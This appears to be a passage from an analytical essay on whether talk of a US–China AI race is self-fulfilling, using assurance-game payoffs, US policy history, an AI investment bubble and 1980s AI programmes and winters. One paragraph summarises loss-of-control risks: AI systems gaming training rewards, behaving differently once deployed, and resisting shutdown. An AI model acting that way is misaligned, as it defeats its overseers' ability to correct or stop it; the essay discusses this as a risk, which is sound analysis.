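A belief about China can produce a race only if the United States would have acted differently under another belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone had a payoff of 5, the United States would race whatever it expected China to do. If those payoffs are right, the critics are wrong to blame the race on talk about China's intentions.

Suppose instead that racing alone is worth only 3, while the other payoffs stay as they were. Each cell gives the American result first.

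| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States knows that China will hold back, it now prefers to hold back too, because 4 is more than 3. If it knows that China will race, it still prefers to race, because 2 is more than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other and prefers racing if it does not.

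Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States, as before. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than two thirds. If *p* is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If *p* is 50 per cent, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5.

In this game, expecting the other side to race can cause it to race. Suppose the US and Chinese governments each think there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will hold back, and both hold back. Speeches and reports then persuade US officials that the chance is only 50 per cent. Racing is now the better choice for the United States, so it starts to race. Chinese officials see this, lower their own estimate and race as well. US officials conclude that the warnings were right, even though China would have held back if they had kept to their first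 estimate.

The opposite belief can also confirm itself. If each government is confident that the other will hold back, both hold back. The payoffs alone do not determine whether the two countries end up with 4 each or 2 each, so, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a shift in expectations could start or stop a race.

Race talk can also change officials' views of how large the prize is. If a government becomes convinced that the first country to reach AGI will dominate all others, its payoff for racing alone returns to 5, and no assurance about China's intentions would persuade it to stop. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is a claim about the prize, not about whether China is racing. So a belief in a decisive advantage may do more to cause a race than a belief in Chinese hostility. It is a less obvious case of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because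 if the belief about the prize is mistaken, the race will not make it true.

### Why winning alone might be worth less

Rendall and colleagues give the main reason to put a lower value on racing alone. They see three dangers in a race: the rival wins, the competition leads to war, or people lose control of an AI far more capable than they are. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third matters here because a country that finished first but could not control its AI would gain nothing by winning.

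Their case for taking this seriously starts with the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its designers want. Developers train systems with rewards that only approximate what they have in mind, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about why a system behaves well, so it may act differently once it is in use. People may not be able to switch it off, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues don't regard disaster as certain, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* compares the situation to two countries racing to finish a nuclear bomb when building it, as well as using it, could cause a catastrophe.

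A race would probably make the danger worse, because an unsafe system is quicker to build than a safe one. Rendall and colleagues expect competing governments to leave less time for safety research, share less of it and keep more secrets. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a similar pressure on armed forces. Errors are most likely soon after a new system becomes usable, but intense competition gives states a reason to deploy it then.

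Suppose the game's original payoffs apply when nobody loses control, and a loss of control gives both countries −15, whoever caused it. If a country racing alone has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, its payoff falls from 5 to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3. A fairly small chance of a very large loss is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

That calculation leaves out the harm that a rival's accident would do to the country that held back. Including it lowers that country's payoff from 0 to −1.5. If the risk of an accident is still 10 per cent when both race, the payoff from mutual racing falls from 2 to 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other side holds back is above about 64 per cent, close to the earlier two thirds. But if haste doubles the risk to 20 per cent when both race, mutual racing is worth −1.4, hardly better than being left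 behind, and the threshold drops to about 9 per cent. On these invented numbers, restraint becomes easy to choose because of the *extra* danger from racing together, not because of the danger of AI in itself. Nobody has a good estimate of that extra danger.

Fear of a rival's victory pushes the threshold the other way. In the simpler game, with racing alone worth 3, a government that rates being left behind at −10 instead of 0 should hold back only if it is more than 92 per cent sure the other will do the same. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was lagging behind a rival. The three compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

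American officials have made statements of this kind. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said while ordering AI into a range of military systems that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was talking about present military uses, not superintelligence. But a government acts on the payoffs its officials see, and an official who thought this way about superintelligence would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

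### How race talk entered American policy

American worry about an AI race with China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The belief that China wanted to lead in AI was true, since its government had said so. Sam Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project" pitch that year went much further. It is a better candidate for a false belief that made itself true, but it is weak evidence of influence, since at least one official who heard it was unconvinced.

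The argument soon proved useful against regulation. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Two years earlier, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to win over the Chinese government. His change of tone is easier to explain by Facebook's needs at the time than by new information about China.

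The National Security Commission on AI had more effect. Its chair, Schmidt, had run Google, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 it warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal money for research, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on the equipment that makes chips. The Pentagon's AI budget requests rose far less than that, but the Biden administration introduced tighter export controls in October 2022. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was one of several people behind them.

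Those controls are the best evidence that the belief changed American conduct. They covered advanced chips and the machines that make them, and they cost American companies sales. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called such controls "misguided", and the trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tightening them. Commercial self-interest therefore cannot easily explain the policy. Some of the officials feared that China would reach AGI first, but the wish to keep the best chips from a military rival could also explain the controls. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior advisers described every move in AI as an attempt to keep China from reaching AGI first.

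The campaign against California's SB 1047, a safety-testing bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is a weaker example by Biggs's test. Opponents had several objections to the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed it on its website, invests in AI companies and would probably have objected to compulsory testing whatever it believed about China.

The same doubt applies to much of what happened in 2025. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks said it proved the decision right. Sacks was justifying the decision after the fact, so the administration must have had other reasons for it. OpenAI's submission to the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times and tied it to every request, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules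 for training data. The finished plan opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It called for fewer regulatory barriers and for discouraging states from passing AI laws. Arbel and Tokson report that industry lobbyists also cited the race to support a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation. A group that Meta funds ran advertisements on the same theme.

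Both administrations called it a race, but they also drew opposite conclusions about chips. Biden's officials restricted sales to China to win the race. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, and the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. The reversal suggests that some officials used "the race" as a popular label for a policy they favoured for other reasons.

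The evidence is weakest on whether American conduct has made the belief true. Werner points to China's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and to a $47.5 billion state fund for the chip industry. But that was China's third such fund in a decade, and the first came years before the 2022 American export controls. Building a domestic chip industry also falls well short of racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear set on such a race but might feel compelled to join one if the American story took hold. So by the critics' own account, the prophecy has not come true, and their argument is a warning about what may happen.

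### Beliefs that are useful and true

Defenders of the race can reply that a claim may suit lobbyists and still be correct. Transformer's history is critical of the race story but acknowledges that some of its advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) questioned the "arms race" label but treated it as obvious that the United States, China and Russia were competing in military AI. By then, the Pentagon's Project Maven was using algorithms in the fight against the Islamic State.

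This reply works against anyone who thinks that exposing the lobbyists refutes them. It is weaker against the argument about AGI, because a country can compete over military drones and targeting with little interest in superintelligence. Defenders of racing therefore also need to claim that China would race whatever the United States did, which Mateusz says is their usual claim. If that is so, the American belief is an accurate prediction, and changing it would only lose the race. The critics answer that China is not racing now. But that is only moderate evidence about what its government would do as AGI came closer, or if an American slowdown made the lead easier to take. Chinese leaders might also be waiting for better chips rather than showing restraint.

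The critics could also be wrong because, as Merton noted, some prophecies defeat themselves when people act to prevent what they have heard will happen. A warning about a reckless race could persuade two governments to avoid one, so people who talk loudly about the danger might do some good, provided they describe it as a danger to both sides and not as a contest to win.

### Betting on a rival's restraint

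Even if the critics are right about how a race begins, it may not be safe for either government to leave one. A depositor in Merton's bank run might know that the bank was solvent before the run began, but once everyone else is withdrawing their money, she should withdraw hers too. Similarly, an American official could believe that Washington's speeches had frightened China into racing, regret those speeches, and still think it foolish to stop alone.

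The assurance game gives this reply some precision. On the simple payoffs, a government should hold back only if it is over two thirds sure that its rival will too, and a frightened government needs to be surer than that. Such confidence seems hard to get. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues say that AI is hard to count and that estimates of its abilities are imprecise. They also expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make any agreement harder to check. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. They propose new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

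Racing is also a bet that a country will win, that its rival won't attack first, and that its engineers can control what they build. The reply shows that restraint is risky for one country acting alone, but not that racing is safe. If competition greatly increases the chance of losing control of AI, racing could be the greater risk even against a rival who probably won't hold back.

Merton did not think people could give up such beliefs through willpower or by being told the truth. Good will, he wrote, "cannot be turned on and off like a faucet". In the 1930s the United States dealt with bank runs by insuring deposits, rather than by lecturing depositors on solvency. A saver who expected to get her money back whatever others did no longer had much reason to withdraw it in a panic.

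A similar protection in AI would raise the value of holding back while the other side races. If a country that had held back could catch up easily, its payoff might be 1 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. If Arbel and Tokson are right that knowledge leaks quickly, the leaks would have this effect. Werner suggests giving other states controlled access to the most capable models, so that they need not fear becoming irrelevant. Rendall and colleagues favour sharing research on how to control AI. A government can do this without trusting its rival, because no country benefits when another loses control of a superintelligence. They compare it to the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

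None of these measures would protect anyone against a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others within months, being left behind would be about as bad as Aschenbrenner says, and access to last year's model would not help much. The dispute over whether belief creates the race therefore depends a good deal on the earlier dispute over how much the winner would gain.

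### The belief that attracts money

The belief that AGI is coming can also help make itself true through private investors, even without rivalry with China. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AGI as a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined technology that people take seriously because it comes from scientists and engineers. Promises about AGI concern a future too distant for anyone to check them today. Meanwhile, they attract investment, make AGI look unavoidable and create a fear of missing out, and the money pays for work that might bring AGI about. Belsunces Gonçalves is not a neutral observer of the technology industry, and he pays less attention to what AI systems can already do than to the promises made about them. But the mechanism he describes could work even if AGI is possible, because investors who expect AGI pay for data centres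 that bring whatever is possible closer.

Such a belief has limits. Biggs's examples include the investment bubble, in which early investors believe that a scheme pays high returns, later ones join, and their money pays the first group, which seems to confirm the belief. A fraudulent scheme can go on like this for a while, but its eventual collapse refutes the belief, whereas a bank's collapse in a run fulfils the belief that it would fail. AI companies sell real products, so they are not frauds of that kind, but the growth of spending on AI does not by itself prove that the expected returns will come.

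Mateusz suggests that if a government project to gain a decisive advantage through AI stalled, another AI winter might begin. Disappointment with the favoured approach could also reduce support for other branches of AI research that experts had thought more promising. A race that began with a mistaken belief about the prize could then end in the retreat from AI that rivalry was supposed to prevent.

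## The case that funding can collapse without anyone agreeing to stop

A retreat can begin without anybody choosing it when a government project stalls, and private funding offers many more ways for this to happen. Governments that fear each other have good reason to refuse an agreed halt, but funding can collapse without a treaty or trust between rivals if investors each conclude that AI won't repay the money. On this view, the race argument doesn't show that funding will continue.

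### A collapse that nobody chooses

In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, opened a conference panel with a worst case that he thought unlikely. AI Magazine printed it in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In this scenario, the Pentagon's big computing programme would collapse because its self-driving vehicles failed to move. Japan's programme would get nowhere, and the Japanese government would leave the field. Start-ups would fail, Texas Instruments and other large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter".

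Roger Schank, another speaker, explained how funders might withdraw together without consulting one another. Large companies were setting up AI groups, often with staff who had little training in the subject. When the groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the most senior officials at the Pentagon, and the government would sour on AI too. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was more confident, saying that government funding was hard to start but, once started, was likely to continue for a time.

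The AI boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) cites estimates of about $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone. But the programs were unreliable at the edges of their subject and expensive to maintain, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the special machines that ran them. A winter followed, which Senator dates from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Research funding fell along with commercial investment, so universities lost funding because of a largely commercial disappointment.

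### How one departure leads to the next

A bank that lends for a data centre, a chipmaker that invests in a developer and a fund that buys the developer's shares may never speak to each other, but all are counting on AI revenue to grow fast. If a leading developer reports poor sales, or interest rates rise, lenders may charge more or refuse to renew loans. Companies that build data centres on credit would then cancel some of them, and the chipmaker would lose orders. Developers would have less computing power and more expensive capital, so they would grow more slowly, which would give the remaining funders a new reason to leave.

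Signs of several of these steps appeared in late 2026. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, were yielding almost 18 per cent. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* linked a fall in chipmakers' shares to news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its customers or lends to them and they spend the money on its products, ties the funders more closely together. If a customer fails, the supplier loses a buyer and an investment at once. The newsletter article *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) quotes new terms from Nvidia, under which its commitments to companies like CoreWeave take effect only if those companies secure financing to buy the equipment. The terms protect Nvidia, but under them its support could disappear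 just when the banks withdraw theirs.

A simple example shows why having many funders may not help. Suppose a hundred investors pay for an industry, and each will leave once a certain number of others have gone. One leaves at the first bad result, another when one has gone, another when two have gone, and so on up to the last, who leaves when ninety-nine have gone. A single bad result then makes all hundred leave. But if the investor who would have left after one departure waits for two, only the first investor leaves and the other ninety-nine stay. An outsider would see almost no difference between the two groups. Sociologists use threshold models of this kind to explain riots.

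In the prisoner's dilemma, a government races whatever it expects its rival to do, but an investor's best choice depends on what other investors will do, as it did for the depositors in Merton's bank. Fear of China hardly affects that choice, since a pension fund that lends money for a data centre doesn't get repaid just because the United States stays ahead.

### Marcus's argument from price wars

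Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks the disappointment will come from the business itself. Since August 2023 he has warned that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, might fail financially. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) argues again that no developer can keep a technical lead, because they all use very similar techniques and train on very similar data. He says they compete on price instead, so profits stay small even when sales are large. In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) extends the argument to Nvidia, which he says can't sell chips endlessly to companies that mostly make no profit from them.

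A price war can make it much harder for a developer to recover the cost of training a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $10 billion to train and that serving one customer for a year costs $60. At a price of $100, the developer earns $40 per customer and recovers the training cost by serving 250 million customers for a year. If a rival with an equally good model forces a 30 per cent price cut, to $70, the developer earns only $10 per customer and needs a billion customers, four times as many. It has to find them before a newer model replaces this one.

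Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, says that Chinese open-weight models "forced price wars". If he is right, competition with China reduces the returns private funders hope for, even as it gives governments a reason to keep going. Senator describes another way competition could end a boom. Companies rushing to be first might release systems they don't understand and cause a disaster, which he expects would lead to harsh regulation and a loss of research funding.

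The similarity Marcus complains about extends to research. Senator looked at the main American AI conference and counted papers whose titles mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He found one in 2022, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. If funders lost faith in that one method, many researchers would suffer at once.

Marcus admits that he got the timing wrong. He writes that high valuations lasted much "longer than I expected", and compares the market to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and has yet to notice. The threshold example suggests why nobody can predict when the market will notice. Still, a warning with no date is hard to refute, and the industry has used the three years since 2023 to find customers. Two of his November worries also eased by the end of the month. He expected Nvidia to stop financing its customers after its chief executive, Jensen Huang,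 lost his post, but Nvidia rehired Huang. He also doubted that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public would go smoothly. Anthropic completed the sale, though its shares soon fell below the offer price.

His case about profits has held up better. Marcus (2026), in *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO*, says the company has had at most one profitable quarter and has nearly $900 billion in future obligations. He is forecasting a collapse in funding for one approach, and thinks a different kind of AI, perhaps a hybrid with older methods based on explicit symbols and rules, could be vastly more valuable. Whether that collapse would become an AI winter depends on whether the money moves to other approaches or leaves the field, as much of it did after the expert systems boom.

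### An American bust that helps China

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, considers how a bust would affect the rivalry. It starts from two pressures on the industry, slower improvement in models and the lack of a clear route to profit. In its scenario, American companies run short of money, lay off skilled staff and raise prices. They turn to defence contracts because government spending is more reliable than consumer demand.

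China's AI industry would suffer too, but Chatham House thinks it could endure the shock better. State investment, subsidies and private capital fund the industry, and its developers have favoured small, cheap models that anyone can adapt. While American companies withdrew to wealthy customers and the military, Chinese ones could sell to developing countries. Buyers there who had built Chinese systems into their infrastructure would find it costly to switch, and Chinese AI would then become the standard across much of the world.

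Chatham House calls this "only one hypothetical future", and part of its premise looks outdated, since models kept improving through 2026. But there is still no clear route to profit. China may also be less protected than the scenario implies, because selling models cheaply leaves little money for new ones, and state support would have to make up the difference for as long as the bust lasted.

If the scenario is right, the United States would retreat from AI as Britain did, and much of the work would move to China. Rivalry between the two countries would keep AI development going, but would not prevent the American retreat.

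A bust would bring about the outcome that advocates of racing most want to avoid, without any American official having chosen it. A government can refuse an agreed halt by declining to sign, but to prevent a bust it would have to find a great deal of money quickly.

### What survived the dot-com crash

Many people in the industry accept that there is a bubble and aren't alarmed by it. In The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, says "We're in a bubble" and compares the present to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Many internet companies collapsed when that boom ended, but Amazon became a giant. Taylor expects some AI companies to fail too, especially data centres built with debt and companies that serve only other AI companies. Because he has an interest in the technology's future, his admission about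 the bubble is more credible than his optimism.

The Week's *The AI bubble* points out that investors have overbuilt real breakthroughs before, including canals and railways. Senator contrasts expert systems, whose boom ended in disillusionment, with the internet, which eventually justified its boom despite the hype. He thinks AI based on language models might justify its boom too.

But the internet's survival doesn't show that funding survived. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that took years to arrive. Several, including WorldCom, went bankrupt, and later owners bought cable cheaply and put it to use. Lucent, which had lent customers money to buy its network equipment, cut its workforce drastically, and its research arm, Bell Labs, shrank. Internet use kept growing throughout. A similar crash in AI could cost research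 much of its funding even as people used chatbots more every year, and by the definition used for Britain that would be a winter.

The equipment left after a collapse might also be less useful this time. A cable can carry traffic for decades, but AI chips lose value within years as better ones appear, and they need a lot of electricity. For a while, cheap computing could help researchers who can't afford it now, but low prices would also discourage anyone from building new data centres. Waters relays a report that SpaceX had cut the rent on some of Nvidia's newest chips by as much as 35 per cent.

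### Whether customers or governments would keep paying

AI now has far more customers than expert systems ever did. The Week reports that 25 per cent of American businesses used AI in October 2026, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from about 2019, answered the fears of its time in much the same way, arguing that AI was earning revenue and that its research relied less on governments than before. No collapse followed in the next few years.

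But customers pay for a service, while much of the money for research comes from investors who expect more customers later. Taylor separates the margin a developer earns by selling a finished model from the fixed cost of training one. A developer that ran out of investors could cut the training and keep selling the model it had, and its customers might not notice for months. Competition discourages this as long as one rich rival keeps training better models, but less so if several developers run short of money at the same time. Something similar happened to expert systems, whose research money dried up while their methods became ordinary features of business databases.

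Some of the revenue that reassures investors may come from other investors. In Asianet Newsable's *Ed Zitron Calls Anthropic IPO ‘Exit Liquidity’*, Zitron, another critic of the industry, cites data suggesting that 1 per cent of customers provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. He describes these customers as mostly unprofitable start-ups funded by venture capital.

Governments might replace some of the lost money, as Chatham House expects the Pentagon to do through its contracts. Whether this would work depends on why funding collapsed. If a panic cut off funding to sound companies, a government guarantee could stop it, as deposit insurance stopped bank runs. But if Marcus is right that the business never made sense, public money would only postpone the losses. Officials would have to judge which had happened while disappointed executives told them AI didn't work, as Schank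 feared.

### What a fall in share prices shows about research

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price can fall a long way without any setback in research. In a standard simplified formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the return investors require minus the profit growth rate they expect. If next year's profit is $1 billion, the required return is 8 per cent and expected growth is 5 per cent, the company is worth about $33 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4 per cent, it is worth $25 billion, a quarter less, though they still expect profits to grow every year. Raising the required return from 8 to 9 per cent, with the growth forecast unchanged at 5 per cent, has the same effect.

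The causes of a real fall are just as hard to separate. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the November falls to worries about debt and the cost of data centres, but also to elections, proposed tariffs and rising inflation. Some of the money may only have moved between rivals. *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 4.1 per cent on the December day when news about OpenAI's revenue sank the shares of OpenAI's suppliers.

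Falling share prices can still damage research. A developer that sells new shares to pay for training raises less from each one, and it may have to pay more to borrow. Staff paid partly in shares have less reason to stay. A company that funds research from advertising or online shopping profits can ignore its share price for longer, if its shareholders allow it.

Better evidence of a winter would come from research budgets, hiring, grants and the number of large training runs, measured over years rather than weeks. Senator lists cancelled industry investment, abandoned pilot projects and grant proposals that avoid the term "AI". Avoiding the term makes a winter hard to measure, because some researchers continue much the same work under names like "decision support" or "optimization".

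## Whether rivalry between states kept past programmes alive

If private investors abandoned AI, governments that feared a rival might fund it instead. American AI funding nevertheless fell during the Cold War, despite the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Accounts of the first American AI winter usually date it from 1974. DARPA, which was created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, was then the field's main funder. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that the agency's inflation-adjusted budget fell steadily from 1970 to 1976. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, moved AI money from basic research to projects with an early military use, and sharply cut speech recognition when it missed its targets. But few people in Washington thought the Soviet Union was ahead in AI, so someone who expects rivalry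 to sustain funding can reply that the two countries were not racing in this field.

Japan provides a fairer test, because in the 1980s several governments believed they were in a race to build intelligent machines.

### The Fifth Generation and the answers to it

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth was meant to reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people through speech and pictures. Its engineers combined parallel processors with logic programming, the method behind the Prolog language that Edinburgh researchers had helped to develop. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion,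 about $417 million, and the staff at around a hundred young engineers.

Japan's plan alarmed other governments more than the state of Japanese computing justified. Roland and Shiman judge that the United States led Japan in virtually every important branch of computing. But Japanese companies had already challenged American ones in cars and consumer electronics, and were doing the same in memory chips, so an announcement about AI was easy to believe. Four large programmes followed in Europe and the United States.

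| Programme | Who paid | Years | Cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982–1992 | ¥54.15 billion | Finished on schedule, without commercial success |
| Alvey | British government and companies | 1983–1988 | £350 million planned | Ministers approved only a much smaller successor |
| ESPRIT | European Community and companies | 1983–1998 | 4.7 billion ECU (a forerunner of the euro) for the first ten years | Its work passed into general European research programmes |
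| MCC | American companies | 1982–2000 | Members' annual contributions | Members closed it |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | DARPA moved the money to supercomputing |

Britain's programme began with a trip to Tokyo in October 1981, when Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, sent a delegation to arrange joint ventures between British and Japanese companies. Ringrose (1994), in *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, reconstructed what followed from interviews with the officials. The Japanese had no interest in British companies but wanted several British academics for the Fifth Generation. The delegates came home "deeply shaken" by how far Japan had got, afraid of losing scientists, and convinced that Britain needed a similar programme. John Alvey of British Telecom chaired the committee that planned it. The government was to pay £200 million over five years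 and industry £150 million.

Ringrose also found motives that had little to do with Japan. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked subsidising companies, so officials at the Department of Industry, who wanted bigger budgets and a new role, designed a scheme that ministers could accept. Companies had to collaborate, pay half the cost and keep to research far from the market. The Ministry of Defence joined partly because it was already considering its own chip programme and could now get similar work for half the price. One industrialist had been urging the government to start a fifth-generation programme before anyone went to Tokyo.

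The European programme, ESPRIT, owed less to Japan's Fifth Generation project than people often say. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* credits the 1981 Tokyo conference with prompting both ESPRIT and Alvey, but it was written for the Japanese project's final evaluation, where such credit was welcome. Ringrose traces ESPRIT to 1980, when a forecasting group at the European Commission recommended it and the industry commissioner, Étienne Davignon, invited Europe's twelve largest computing and electronics companies to discuss their weak position. He wanted them to manufacture together, but they would agree only to joint research. They worried about American as well as Japanese competition, so the Tokyo announcement can at most have sped up an existing plan.

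In the United States, computer and chip companies set up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 to share research they would normally have kept from one another. Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency, led it. Its best-known AI project, Cyc, tried to write down everyday common sense in a form a computer could reason with.

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which added $1 billion to its computer research between 1983 and 1993. That was about $90 million a year, more than the 1982 budget of the office that had run most of DARPA's computing research. Robert Kahn, the head of that office, had wanted more money for years and had made a growing budget a condition of taking the job in 1979. The budget was already recovering when Japan made its announcement. To win over Congress and the armed forces, DARPA's director,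 Robert Cooper, promised three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles.

Roland and Shiman count Japan as one of four causes of the initiative, along with Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, Ronald Reagan's military build-up and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They think the Japanese threat alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet one did. For researchers, they write, the Fifth Generation was "both a threat and a lever". In both Britain and the United States, it gave people who already wanted money for computing an argument that politicians would listen to.

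### What fear of Japan did for British AI

The AI part of Alvey was small. The programme's planners avoided the term "AI" and set aside £26 million, about 7 per cent of the total, for what they called "intelligent knowledge based systems". Chip design and manufacture got £115 million. This is not surprising, since the committee contained several industrialists from large electronics companies and one academic.

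The £26 million still made a difference. In 1981 the research council that had commissioned Lighthill's survey, by then renamed, planned to cut its spending on such systems heavily over the next five years. This would have been British AI's second cut from the same funder, but Alvey gave the council a way to stay in the field. Alvey is better evidence that rivalry protected AI than any of the other programmes, because the council had already planned the cut that would have come without that rivalry.

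Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, was the only academic on the committee and had also gone on the Tokyo mission. In October 1982 he co-wrote a review of British AI, cited by Agar, that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. It is hard to tell how much Japan influenced this recommendation and how much AI's own progress did, since expert systems had become useful in the meantime.

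Britain's retreat lasted about ten years. Competition did a good deal to end it, much as Dafoe's theory would predict, but did not shorten it much. American researchers were far ahead of British ones throughout the 1970s, but the council did not restore what it had cut. British ministers acted only after a foreign government had published a plan and their own officials had returned from abroad frightened.

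### Why the race did not prevent the next winter

The AI winter that followed the expert systems boom began in the late 1980s, while governments were still funding the programmes meant to put them ahead of rival states. The history of Strategic Computing shows how this could happen.

DARPA's plan depended on a general-purpose expert system, a program that could combine several methods of reasoning and serve the self-driving vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the battle planner. The researchers got many of the parts to work separately but never joined them. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought a funder should wait for a field that was already advancing. Expert systems were not advancing, so he cut AI funding and put more money into new kinds of computer.

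Rivalry with the Soviet Union took money away from AI. In 1985 Congress passed a law to reduce the deficit, and President Reagan protected his missile defence programme from the cuts because the government was more anxious about missiles than about AI. The cuts therefore fell more heavily on other defence research, including Strategic Computing.

Schwartz's successor, Barry Boehm, restored the AI money after leading researchers convinced him that the field needed DARPA. But his projects were more modest, and the agency soon gave up the aim of machine intelligence. Americans still feared Japan, and by 1989 they worried that it would take over supercomputers as it had taken over memory chips. That September the White House science office published a plan for "high performance computing", meaning very fast machines for problems such as predicting the weather and designing drugs. The plan called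 for new federal spending, rising to almost $600 million in its fifth year. DARPA put its effort into this plan and let Strategic Computing disappear without publicly assessing it.

Rivalry with Japan thus kept American money in computing but not in AI. A government that wants to stay ahead of another country can choose to compete in a different field, and has good reason to if AI disappoints. The United States and China could remain fierce rivals while their officials moved money from AI to chips, drones or batteries.

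A second possibility is that the rivalry made the programmes fail together, because each government copied the others. There is some evidence of copying. Derek Roberts of the British company GEC worked on the chip plans for Alvey and ESPRIT at the same time. He told Ringrose that the quickest way to write the British paper was to take the European one and delete whatever concerned Siemens and Thomson, two continental companies. Philip Hughes of the software company Logica carried his British software plans to Brussels. In AI, Japan and the United States made a similar mistake. The Japanese built special machines for logic programs, and DARPA bought researchers special machines for Lisp, a programming language used in AI, just as the field was turning to cheaper general-purpose computers.

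But no programme seems to have ended because another had failed. Alvey ran out in 1988 because British ministers had decided to leave more research to industry. Schwartz cut American AI because of its results. Both decisions took effect while the Fifth Generation had years left to run, when fear of Japan should have made them hardest to justify. The programmes shared the same technical disappointment, but governments responded differently. The European Community renewed ESPRIT, a broad industrial scheme in which AI was a small part.

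The evidence that rivalry softened the winter is better. Strategic Computing kept paying for AI after commercial investors had lost interest, and some of the work was good. By late 1989 a speech recognition system with a thousand-word vocabulary could understand any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy. In 1990 the army used a planning program from the initiative to help move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman also conclude that the American lead over Japan in AI grew during the decade, although they give much of the credit to other programmes and to industry.

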